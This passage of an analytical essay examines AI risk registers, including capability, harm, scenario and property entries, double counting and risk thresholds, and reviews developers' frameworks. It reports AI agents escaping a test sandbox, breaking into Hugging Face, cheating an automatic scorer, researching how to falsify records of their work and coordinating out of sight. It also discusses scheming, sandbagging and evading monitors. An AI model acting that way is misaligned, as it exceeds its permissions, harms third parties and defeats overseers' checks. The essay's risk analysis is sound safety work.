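Other developers set a measured rate as the limit. Meta's example criteria include a minimum score on MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 used the same benchmark and made a dishonesty rate below one in two a condition of deployment. Outsiders can run the test and check whether a model passes. But a model could lie in 49% of the test's scenarios and still meet xAI's criterion, and it is hard to see what level of harm that rate corresponds to. The test is also public, so a model may recognise it.

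### The review of DeepMind's scheming argument

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published one of the most explicit arguments that a property poses no severe risk. They set out to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They argued entirely from the model's abilities and did not try to prove that it had no such aims. They said a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans, and used stand-in tasks to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of the two.

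Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read it separately, to avoid influencing one another. They then checked its logic and the literature behind it, made their own list of ways the model could cause harm, and wrote three counter-arguments. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft. The reviewers found the argument unusually clear for a public justification for releasing a model, but also found large gaps.

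One gap was criticality, or how much rigour the stakes demand. Safety engineers judge it from the severity of the harm, how widely people are exposed to it, and how easily someone could control it. DeepMind provided no such analysis and did not define "severe harm", so Barrett and colleagues defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Exposure was uncertain because DeepMind said the argument covered "internal deployment", which could mean its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls Android and Chrome. Control was uncertain because scheming is covert by definition. The reviewers concluded that criticality was high. In cars or aircraft, a similar profile would call for a formal hazard analysis and numerical risk targets, neither of which DeepMind had published.

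DeepMind informally described three threats (sabotage of code, research and decisions), without severity ratings or any argument that the list was complete. The reviewers looked for other pathways to harm and found some that required neither stealth nor situational awareness. In one, a researcher sets up a test environment badly and gives an agent a privileged account and open internet access. The agent then needs only hacking skill and the ability to plan over a long period. This is very close to case C, which could therefore happen even if Gemini lacked everything DeepMind tested for. In another pathway, staff hand over more and more work to a well-behaved model until they no longer understand their own systems well enough to step in.

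Barrett and colleagues also challenged the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They cited a faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, although nobody had hidden anything. Their other main example, a 2012 software error that lost the trading firm Knight Capital about $460 million, is weaker because the loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold.

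The reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did not show the relevant skills on DeepMind's tasks, and weak support for the claim that it lacked them in deployment. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. It had also mostly tested the bare model, one of eleven components the reviewers identified in a deployed system, along with its memory, tools and the people who supervise it. The reviewers gave their judgements in words because they thought probabilities would be too subjective. That objection applies to any calculation of this kind, including the sandbagging example above.

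They noticed at the outset that the argument covered the capability for scheming but not the propensity, and did not develop the point. They also judged the argument by the standard for a release decision, although it was unclear whether DeepMind had used it to make one. If DeepMind meant it as research, the missing criticality analysis is a smaller fault, but the pathways that bypass the argument matter either way.

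Such an entry may also not stay valid for long. DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. But situational awareness makes agents more useful, so developers are working to improve it, which steadily removes the inability that the entry relies on.

### Hazard or risk source

Whether deception should have its own row depends partly on whether it is a hazard. Feakins and colleagues treat deceptive alignment as a hazardous event and define a hazard as broadly as ISO does, so a tendency to deceive easily meets their definition. OpenAI comes closer to calling deception a risk source, since it says that some Research Categories create no direct risk but could undermine safeguards against other risks. Ziosi and colleagues use a narrower idea of a hazard, as something with a harmful property built in. That also seems to exclude deception in general,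 because a model that bluffs in a card game harms nobody.

Whether a register should treat deception as a hazard or a risk source probably depends on who is deceived. If a model falsely tells a hospital that its backups are complete, it takes only a system failure for harm to follow, so a register could reasonably treat this as a hazard. Hiding a skill from testers harms nobody until someone, or the model itself, uses the skill. That kind of deception fits better as a risk source, recorded against each entry that relies on the tests.

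Feakins and colleagues also ask when a flaw in a model's goals, if it is a hazard, becomes a hazardous event. It could be only when the damage could reach billions of dollars, or only in a very capable model that is scheming. They leave open who should decide. Labelling something a hazard has practical consequences because safety engineers try to eliminate a hazard before they try to reduce its risk, and no developer has shown that it can eliminate deception from a capable model.

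The EU's Code of Practice puts deception in two places. Under loss of control, deception is one possible source of the risk, alongside misalignment and resistance to changes in a model's goals. Under harmful manipulation, it is a means of distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. These are different acts, because in loss of control the model typically deceives the people overseeing it, whereas in harmful manipulation it deceives the public or an official, often because a user has told it to.

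In its governance framework, written partly to comply with the Code, OpenAI names model deception as a source of loss of control but does not use the word in its description of harmful manipulation. It has no tiers for manipulation yet and argues that monitoring after release addresses manipulation better than testing beforehand. A single entry called "deception" would need evidence on both risks, and a test of whether a model reports its own work honestly gives little evidence of whether it would help run a network of fake accounts.

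### Training, monitoring and limits on access

OpenAI groups its safeguards for more capable models into alignment, monitoring and security measures that limit what a model can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how these safeguards vary by stage. The company contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and guards against both misuse and misalignment after release.

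Training is the only one of these that changes the property itself. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1% in tests, and suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. However, a model may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble its training. To check for this, OpenAI built several of Astra's tests after training, including the one with the automatic reviewer. Simple instructions also help. Sol's rate of unintended outcomes in office work fell from 18.8% to 8.0% when OpenAI gave it a written policy on when to ask for approval.

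Monitoring catches misbehaviour that training has not prevented. OpenAI's system alerts staff, who can stop the work. But monitors that read a model's reasoning depend on that reasoning being informative, and Astra's is less informative than Sol's. Monitors that also see the model's actions are much better at spotting sabotage, though subtle underperformance is still hard to tell from an honest mistake.

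Limits on access, such as isolated networks and narrow permissions, depend least on the model's honesty. They are the most useful mitigation for case C, where the agents found a route that engineers had overlooked, but they are harder to apply to a product whose customers want it to browse the web and run their software.

For Astra's public release, OpenAI treats the model's underlying alignment as the main protection and says there is no substitute for it. The company therefore relies most on the safeguard whose evidence a deceptive model could most easily distort. OpenAI also says it will not accept a further fall in monitorability beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. This limit could be the acceptance criterion for a property entry, but OpenAI's system card gives no figure for it.

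## How one risk comes to be counted twice

Case C could go under hacking capability, leaked company data, escaped agents, or a tendency to ignore limits. If a register has rows for two of these, it counts case C twice, and adding up the rows overstates the risk. Developers need totals to compare two models or to decide whether releasing one is tolerable. A total is right only if each possible event belongs to exactly one row.

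### Risk as a set of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario s, a likelihood p and a consequence x. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, …, N

The definition has lasted, and Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still builds on it.

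Kaplan and Garrick point out that each scenario is a category of scenarios. "Pipe break", for example, includes breaks of many kinds and sizes, each causing slightly different damage. The analyst therefore has to decide where one category ends and the next begins. Kaplan and Garrick's one condition, given in a footnote, is that the categories must be mutually exclusive, so that no event appears in more than one.

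Kaplan and Garrick plot a risk as a curve. They sort the scenarios by damage and add up the likelihoods, starting from the worst, so the curve shows, for each level of damage, the likelihood of at least that much. The scenarios must not overlap, because an event that fits two of them would be added twice.

"On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" defines a risk as a set of scenarios with their likelihoods and consequences, and a hazard as the same set without the likelihoods. A capability entry is close to a hazard, because it covers everything that might follow from a skill but has no single figure for likelihood. Nobody can add such entries properly until someone attaches likelihoods to the scenarios behind them. A manager may still add them informally by counting the rows rated High, and three High rows look worse than one even if all three describe the same danger.

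### Frequencies and probabilities

A frequency is how often something happens, on average, in a given period. A probability, in Kaplan and Garrick's usage, is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recommends frequencies for situations that repeat and probabilities for one-off events, such as a mission to Mars. If a situation could repeat but nobody has measured the frequency, he recommends a probability curve over the possible frequencies.

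The yearly frequencies of separate scenarios can be added. If one kind of attack happens 0.020 times a year and another 0.010 times, attacks of either kind happen 0.030 times a year. Because these frequencies are average counts, they can be added even if one kind of attack makes the other more likely.

Because both events may happen in the same year, the chance of at least one is the sum of their chances minus the chance of both. The same rule applies to two alternative routes through one attack.

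If two independent events have yearly probabilities of 0.020 and 0.010, the chance of both happening in a year is 0.0002, so adding the probabilities counts very little twice. The double counting is much larger for common events. If three independent kinds of fraud have a 50%, 40% and 30% chance of happening in a year, their probabilities add up to an impossible 120%, while the chance of at least one happening is 79%.

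Two rows that describe the same event overlap much more than two rows for separate events that happen to occur in the same period. The overlap can be as large as the smaller of the two estimates, and it inflates the sum of the rows' frequencies as well as the sum of their probabilities. Double counting is an example of a problem Kaplan described, in which people use different words with the same meaning.

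Removing duplicates can also delete entries that should stay. Kaplan draws scenarios as branching trees and shows that branches from two different trees can end in the same state. Hospitals might lose their records to criminals who broke in with a model's help, or to agents that escaped from a test. The harm is the same, but these are two events, and the register should count both.

### Adding up the three cases

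The frequencies in this table and all totals calculated from them are invented. The cases run from most to least severe.

| Case | Times a year | Times a year, this severe or worse |
|---|---|---|
| B, power grid | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| A, hospital ransom | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| C, escaped agents | 0.005 | 0.035 |

Suppose a register has one entry for cyber capability and one for autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without direction. The cyber entry covers all three cases, or 0.035 events a year. The autonomy entry covers case C, where nobody is watching the agents, and also case B if we assume that the state-linked group leaves the model to work through the substation software by itself. Cases B and C together come to 0.015 events a year. Adding the two entries counts these cases twice and gives 0.050, which is 43% more than the true 0.035.

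Case A is counted correctly, but case B is counted twice. As a result, blackouts seem to happen 0.020 times a year, as often as hospital attacks, when they happen half as often.

Each unit of entry leads to its own kind of overlap:

| Unit of entry | Rows | Sum | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Cyber 0.035; autonomy 0.015 | 0.050 | 43% |
| Harm | Hospitals cannot treat patients 0.030; a region loses electricity 0.010; a company loses data 0.005 | 0.045 | 29% |
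| Scenario | A 0.020; B 0.010; C 0.005 | 0.035 | None |
| Property, next to a capability | Cyber 0.035; agents ignore set limits 0.005 | 0.040 | 14% |

Case B counts twice in the harm register because a blackout also stops hospitals from treating patients. Kaplan and Garrick allow damage to have several dimensions, such as lives and property, so the blackout can stay on one row that lists the harm to both households and hospitals. But the hospital row then no longer shows everything that could happen to hospitals.

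Property entries can also lead to double counting. A deceptive model makes the estimates in other rows less reliable, but this doubt is not an event, so it has no frequency of its own. A developer who raises the estimate for case B because of possible sandbagging, and also gives sandbagging its own frequency, counts the same worry twice.

Scenario entries are best at avoiding double counting because each one describes events, but two scenarios can still overlap. A gang that copies a hospital's records before encrypting them fits a data-theft scenario and a ransomware scenario equally well. The register needs a rule for these attacks, such as recording any attack that involves encryption under ransomware.

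### A filter credited too widely

Suppose the developer adds a filter that stops 90% of misuse by outside users. The filter does nothing about case C, because the developer's own test agents do not go through it.

| Case | Before the filter | True residual | Residual if the cyber entry takes the full 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| B | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
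| Total | 0.035 | 0.008 | 0.0035 |

With a single cyber entry, the developer would naturally reduce the whole row by 90%, to 0.0035, which is less than half the true residual risk. The mistake also changes what the developer would do next. Case C makes up five-eighths of the true residual risk, so the obvious next step is to isolate the test machines. In the single entry, Case C appears to be only one-seventh of the risk, which makes further work on customer accounts seem more useful.

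If the developer also credits the autonomy entry with the full 90%, that row falls to 0.0015 and the register's total is 0.005. This total is 38% too low, but it looks plausible because double counting has pushed it up while the excessive credit has pushed it down.

A narrower row does not remove the problem entirely. A developer probably measured the 90% against typical attackers, and a state-linked group would try harder. If the filter stopped only half of that group's attempts, case B would be 0.005 and the true total would be 0.012.

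A developer can also count one filter's effect twice on the same row. If the estimate of 0.002 for case A comes from tests with the filter on, and someone then reduces it by 90% to account for the filter, the row shows 0.0002. The evidence field therefore has to state whether the safeguards were on during the tests.

Similarly, the combined effect of two safeguards depends on whether their failures are related. If refusals and account monitoring each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently, 1% get through. But a request disguised well enough to get past the refusals may also get past the monitoring. If half of the attempts that get past the refusals also get past the monitoring, 5% get through.

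### Passing a limit by splitting

Without the filter, a developer that accepts any entry with a frequency of no more than 0.025 a year would accept all three scenario entries, at 0.020, 0.010 and 0.005, but reject the cyber entry, at 0.035. The model, the attackers and the safeguards are the same in both registers, so the results differ only because the risk is divided into entries differently.

Under Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk, dividing a category into smaller ones leaves the risk curve unchanged, because the likelihoods of the parts add up to that of the whole. A limit on the curve would therefore give the same result before and after the split, but a limit on each row does not.

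A limit per entry also allows more total risk as the register grows, because each new row adds its own allowance. Three rows may total up to 0.075 events a year, and ten rows up to 0.25, or one event every four years.

Splitting an entry need not be dishonest. A careful team that separates attacks on hospitals from attacks on power grids will have more rows with smaller numbers than a careless team with one row for hacking, so it will more easily stay under a limit applied to each row. But splitting is also an easy way to cheat. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) warn in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that limits on estimated risk may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. Splitting an entry can get each row under the limit without artificially lowering any estimate, so a reviewer who checks the rows one at a time will find nothing wrong.

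### Risk matrices and lists of hazards

Many safety standards use a risk matrix instead of a numerical limit. The matrix is a table that turns a severity category and a probability category into a rating. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) is a widely used example. Engineers give each hazard a severity from Negligible to Catastrophic and a probability from Improbable to Frequent, and the matrix rates the risk Low, Medium, Serious or High. An authorized official must accept the risk before the hazard can affect anyone.

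Splitting a hazard can lower its rating here too. A hypothetical hazard has Critical severity, which includes losses of $1 million to $10 million, and a probability of 0.004. Under the example probability levels in the standard's appendix, it is Occasional and rates Serious. If an engineer lists it as five hazards with a probability of 0.0008 each, every one is Remote and rates Medium. The standard requires a representative of the system's users to formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, so the split removes that requirement. The matrix limits this effect, because a Critical or Catastrophic hazard never rates below Medium unless the engineers eliminate it.

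Sometimes a harm comes as many small incidents. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under an earlier military standard, MIL-STD-882C. One leaks an ounce five times an hour, and the other leaks ten pounds once a week. The small leak gets the lower rating, but it adds up to more than 52 pounds a week. A model that helps with thousands of small scams poses the same kind of risk, and California's SB 53 would also miss it because of its single-incident rule.

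The choice of exposure measure can also split a risk. The appendix to the Department of Defense standard defines frequency as the number of accidents divided by a measure of exposure, such as flight hours, miles driven or years of service. The invented 0.035 events a year, spread over a billion tasks, comes to 3.5 in 100 billion per task. That is far below one in a million, the upper limit of the standard's lowest probability level for a hazard that still exists. The standard requires programmes to document their numerical definitions of probability, so a reader can at least redo the division.

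The mandatory parts of the standard refer to system-level risk but give no rule for adding hazards together, and ratings such as Medium could not be added anyway. Clemens argues in the journal *Professional Safety* that listed hazards tend to be independent, so the sum of their risks approximates the total for the system. That is reasonable for a machine with a hot surface and an exposed blade, but much less so for an AI model, where one capability may contribute to most of the hazards on the list.

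Clemens also warns that rating a hazard by its worst credible outcome, as engineers have long done, can make the risk look too low. The cyber entry has the same problem because its severity is that of the blackout, which happens 0.010 times a year. If the developer uses that frequency, the entry leaves out cases A and C, but if it uses 0.035, the entry makes blackouts look more than three times as frequent as they are.

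Matrices can still be useful. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends one as a screening tool for deciding which issues need treatment first and which can wait. A rough ranking is enough for that, provided someone checks whether several of the issues that can wait are parts of one larger risk.

### Limits on the total

The Hazards Forum's *Cascading and Interconnected Hazards Workshop* (2025) distinguishes risk appetite, the overall amount of risk an organisation will accept to reach its goals, from risk tolerance, the variation it can accept for an individual risk or objective. Koessler and colleagues report that other writers use both terms to mean a risk threshold. A register should therefore state whether a limit applies to one entry or to all of them.

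A limit on the total settles the earlier disagreement, because splitting a risk into several entries no longer helps it pass. If the developer accepts at most 0.025 events a year in total, the scenario register and the single cyber entry both fail at 0.035, and both pass once the filter brings the true residual down to 0.008.

Double counting affects the decision when the limit applies to the total. With a total limit of 0.040, the true figure of 0.035 would pass, while the register with overlapping cyber and autonomy entries would fail at 0.050. Under a limit per entry, that overlap would have done no harm, because nobody adds the entries together. A developer that moves from a limit per entry to a total limit therefore has to remove the overlaps first.

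In the UK nuclear industry, according to Koessler and colleagues, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Because these limits cover the whole plant, an operator gains nothing by listing more scenarios for it. In US aviation, the probability of failure conditions that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. If an engineer applied that figure to each condition separately, an aircraft with 100 such conditions could have a total probability of one in ten million per flight hour.

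The EU's AI Act, which Koessler and colleagues also quote, requires that for high-risk AI systems both the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk be acceptable. For general-purpose models, the Code of Practice likewise asks for a judgement on overall systemic risk. Requiring both makes sense because a total can hide risk concentrated on a few people. Oil and gas facilities in the US, for example, must meet stricter limits for especially vulnerable groups in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. A limit for each entry also gives its owner something definite to meet. The developer can set these limits as shares of the total, so that each new entry reduces the allowances of the others.

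A single total ignores severity, so the figure of 0.035 counts a regional blackout and a company's data leak as one event each. Multiplying each frequency by a severity score would separate them, but Kaplan and Garrick reject "probability times consequence" as a definition of risk because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They prefer the whole curve of frequency against severity. A developer could partly follow them by setting limits at several points on the curve, such as 0.005 events a year at least as bad as a blackout and 0.025 events a year of any kind. The invented register exceeds both limits before the filter but meets them after it, with figures of 0.001 and 0.008.

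The total is also less certain than the number of rows suggests. Kaplan and Garrick add uncertain frequencies by combining the probability curves, and they use a different formula when the uncertainties depend on one another. The estimates for cases A, B and C all rest partly on the same hacking tests. Suppose the standard deviation of each estimate equals the estimate itself. The total would then have a standard deviation of about 0.023 if the errors were unrelated, because they would partly cancel, and 0.035 if one flawed test threw off all three estimates together.

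Koessler and colleagues think AI risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. They recommend that companies set a risk limit, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. Splitting can return when companies choose the thresholds. If a developer sets thresholds for three capabilities that lead to separate events, each at the point where that capability alone would reach a limit of 0.025, the thresholds together allow a risk of 0.075.

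In Kaplan and Garrick's view, a correct total under a sensible limit does not make a risk acceptable. They argue that a risk is acceptable only as part of the option with the best mix of costs, benefits and risks, and that it is unacceptable if someone could reduce it at small cost. The filtered register's total of 0.008 events a year is well under the limit. But if the developer could cheaply isolate its test machines and remove most of case C's 0.005, that total would still be too high by their standard.

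## How risks fall outside every entry

A register's total is too high if it counts a risk twice and too low if it misses one. A missing risk is harder to notice because there is no row to check. A risk can be missing because the unit of entry cannot express it, because a rule for admitting entries excludes it, or because nobody thought of it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The real incident that resembles case C happened while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not intend to release. Between 8 and 13 July 2026, agents got out of their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they also had administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance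 of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published its own findings the same day, after two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days on site at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

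The agents were working on ExploitGym, and 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the attack, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. These accounts are compatible, because most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating but believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

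OpenAI had also run the tests without many of the safeguards that surround its public products, and without the monitors that read agents' reasoning. It later found that the rate at which a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation, when it already knew what had happened.

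The independent evidence is good but incomplete. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. They had to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts using AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### Where the incident fits under each unit

Neither OpenAI nor METR sorted the incident into a register, so the classification in this table is illustrative.

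| Unit | Nearest entry | What the entry covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | OpenAI's cybersecurity category | The skill to break in | Why the agents used the skill, and how they pooled it |
| Harm | An outside company loses data and service | The damage to Hugging Face | The whole event, if the register lists only catastrophes |
| Scenario | None, if the list contains only criminals and states | Nothing | The developer's own agents as attackers |
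| Property | Agents ignore set limits | The tendency to overstep | How far the tendency depends on the test's setup |

The capability register had a relevant row, since OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity. Its Preparedness Framework warned that a model with this skill and long-range autonomy might get past sandboxes and monitors, which could compromise OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. The gap was in the mitigations. The safeguards that a High rating requires against a misaligned model apply to large-scale internal deployment, and it is unclear whether a test run counts. If it does not, those safeguards did not cover the tests that supplied evidence for the row.

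A capability row also describes one model, usually working on one task. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Testing a single agent would not have revealed this.

The incident caused harm, but far less than OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires. Meta's outcome about losing the ability to monitor fits the incident as poorly as it fits case C, because the monitors were not running and the agents had no need to evade them. Meta's outcome about losing the ability to evaluate comes closer, because agents researched how to falsify the records of their own work. They succeeded at some point in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, always on a small scale.

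A scenario register could add the developer's agents as an actor, but a formula that multiplies attempts by the chance of success would still mislead. Suppose 1,200 agents are assumed to be isolated, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way into a company. The expected number of successes is 1.2, and the chance of at least one is about 70%. But if the first agent to succeed can tell the others, hundreds could follow it in. The formula would need a term for communication, which nobody would include if they assumed the agents were isolated.

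The property register comes closest to covering the incident. OpenAI identified four tendencies behind it: cheating for a higher score, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from other agents. A row for "agents ignore set limits" would cover most of these, but a row for deception would not, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

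Even a row for the right property could have held the wrong rate. The production setup made the behaviour much rarer, whereas developers usually worry that a model behaves better in tests than in use. A rate measured under production conditions could have been more than a hundred times too low for the tests. Agents also responded to one another. One hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, then went ahead when another told it to. Others read the board and declined to join. Testing each agent alone would have revealed little about either response.

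### Affordances and setting

All four units treat the setting as background. In this incident the setting included impossible tasks, weak safeguards, a shared internal service and a lot of computing time. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks also tend to neglect affordances and deployment context. They point out that a frontier system's capabilities depend on its context, prompts, tools and interactions with other software. A capability row that omits the setting may therefore be wrong about the capability too.

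Developers take some account of affordances. OpenAI may have to reassess a model if it allows fine-tuning, releases the weights or adds significant features. Meta promises to update its published report if it deploys a model with more affordances than before. In both cases, a change of setting is a reason to test the model again, but the setting does not get its own entry. These rules mostly cover products, so they help little when a developer gives a research model a flawed test environment.

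OpenAI has since begun requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations involving tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August it announced a revision of its framework that is also meant to better reflect the environments in which models operate. In September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives early guidelines for the documentation it thinks should precede any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

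A register could fill this gap with, for example, a row for agents with strong hacking skills that run on machines sharing services with the rest of the company. The row would have to include isolation and monitoring, but also measures unlikely to appear in a cybersecurity row, such as removing impossible tasks from the test or rewarding agents for reporting them. OpenAI is now training its models to report such tasks.

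### Rules for admitting entries

Even if a unit can express a risk, a developer's rules may still exclude it. OpenAI's and Meta's rules are similar partly because OpenAI drew on Meta's earlier framework, so the similarity is weak evidence that the rules are right. The examples in the last column are illustrative, except for the one about nuclear weapons.

| Criterion | OpenAI | Meta | A risk it could exclude |
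|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable | Tests must closely track the potential for severe harm | Not a separate criterion, but Meta must be able to simulate a scenario | Help with nuclear weapons, which OpenAI cannot fully study without classified information |
| Net new | Impossible as described with tools of about 2021 | Impossible as described without general-purpose AI | Fraud that criminals already commit at the same scale and cost |
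| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly remedy it | The same | Unfair hiring decisions that build up slowly and that courts can correct |

Each rule has a sensible reason behind it. If a developer cannot measure a capability, it cannot say when the model has crossed a threshold. If existing tools already allow the harm, withholding a model may achieve little. If people can correct a harm as it develops, the developer can deal with it after release. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms, such as those that unfold gradually, may not meet its criteria. It calls them serious and handles them through other safety processes.

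Measurability is the hardest of the three to defend, because it excludes risks based on the state of the science rather than the size of the danger. OpenAI used to track "model autonomy" as a whole. In 2025 it kept self-improvement as a Tracked Category but moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to its Research Categories, because it considered the threat models too immature. thezvi objected that defending only against dangers one can describe in detail was "doomed", especially for autonomy. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That makes the objection look stronger, but the demotion was not the whole problem, since OpenAI still required a report on safeguards against misalignment if an autonomous model was High in a Tracked Category.

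A risk can meet the rule on novelty just by involving a new scale, cost or type of attacker. Ransomware attacks on hospitals already happen, but case A could pass because the attackers have little skill. Case B could pass if the model makes the attack on the grid much cheaper. Case C involves a new type of attacker, but a single company's losses would fall well short of what either developer counts as severe harm. A register that applies these rules strictly would exclude small incidents that give warning of larger ones.

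### Persuasion

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity and weapons. A model would have been rated Critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. The 2025 version dropped persuasion, listing it in neither the Tracked nor the Research Categories.

OpenAI gave several reasons for the change. It already prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views, and it investigates influence operations. It thinks many of the problems need solutions across society, such as labels that show where content came from. It also said that persuasion did not fit its criteria, without specifying which one. An AI safety researcher outside the company told Fortune (2025) anonymously that handling persuasion through the terms of service was reasonable, because persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release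 and more ambiguous than help with a biological attack. Another commentator told Fortune that the change was a mistake as models grow more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was putting revenue first.

thezvi makes a more precise objection. The only criterion he could find that would exclude persuasion is the one requiring harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. That criterion assumes that people who notice a slow harm will act to stop it. If a model is persuasive enough, though, it may convince them not to, or convince its testers that it isn't very persuasive. The argument works for a model near the old Critical threshold. It is weaker for ordinary propaganda, which opponents can see and answer.

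Two 2026 studies weaken the claim that persuasion is too hard to test. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested slower influence in an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot that covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy moved opinion by about one percentage point over eight weeks, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

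Experimenters can evidently measure persuasion, and current models already outperform expert humans at it. Neither result comes near OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and the small effect of covert persuasion gives some support to the view that the danger is manageable for now. But the results seem to make persuasion a reasonable candidate for a Research Category, which does not require proof of severe harm.

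The EU's Code of Practice requires providers to assess harmful manipulation whether or not it meets OpenAI's criteria, so OpenAI lists it in the governance framework it wrote for regulators. The risk has an entry in that document but not in another OpenAI document. The regulatory entry has no tiers yet, so no test result can move the risk from one level to the next.

### Risks nobody thought of

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that no list of worrying scenarios can be complete. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, published the piece, but the views are the writers' own. Bridge builders, they argue, know roughly how bad a collapse could be, but frontier developers don't know the limits of what could go wrong. Developers can ask experts for plausible dangers and watch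 for early signs of each, but the list will contain only what those experts can imagine. A system that surpasses people in new ways may do something nobody could have predicted.

Covering every known pathway therefore does not show that the total risk is low. Collman and colleagues add that, against a system strongly optimised to find weak points, protecting 99% of the possible targets could mean succeeding only 1% of the time. This figure depends on the opponent searching for the gap, as criminals and states do and as the agents at Hugging Face did. Accidents do not seek out gaps, so covering 99% of the ways they could happen would usually prevent most of them.

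One example of a known omission is persuasion, which Anthropic left out of the commitments in its March 2025 policy because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. Anthropic also promised to make a compelling case that it had not left out any threat that posed substantial risk. Those positions are hard to reconcile, because understanding a danger poorly is not evidence that it is small.

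Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the total risk, including risk from unknown sources, and to stop if it exceeds the expected benefits. They accept that the number may be a guess. It would be hard to audit, and a developer with a model to sell could easily choose a low one. But leaving unknown risks out of the total treats them as zero, which is also a guess and almost certainly too low.

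OpenAI's 2023 framework had a process for identifying unknown risks, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. thezvi complains that the 2025 version dropped unknown unknowns as a category and left OpenAI to revise the framework once a new risk became known. Meta admits in a footnote that it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario. Under its second framework, a model can reach "critical" if it introduces a new catastrophic risk whose likelihood or severity Meta cannot adequately characterise, but someone still has to notice the risk first.

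Developers can make the unknown part smaller, for example through structured search, in which they go through the parts of a system and examine how each could fail. When Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues searched this way in their review of DeepMind's scheming argument, they found a danger very similar to the one at Hugging Face.

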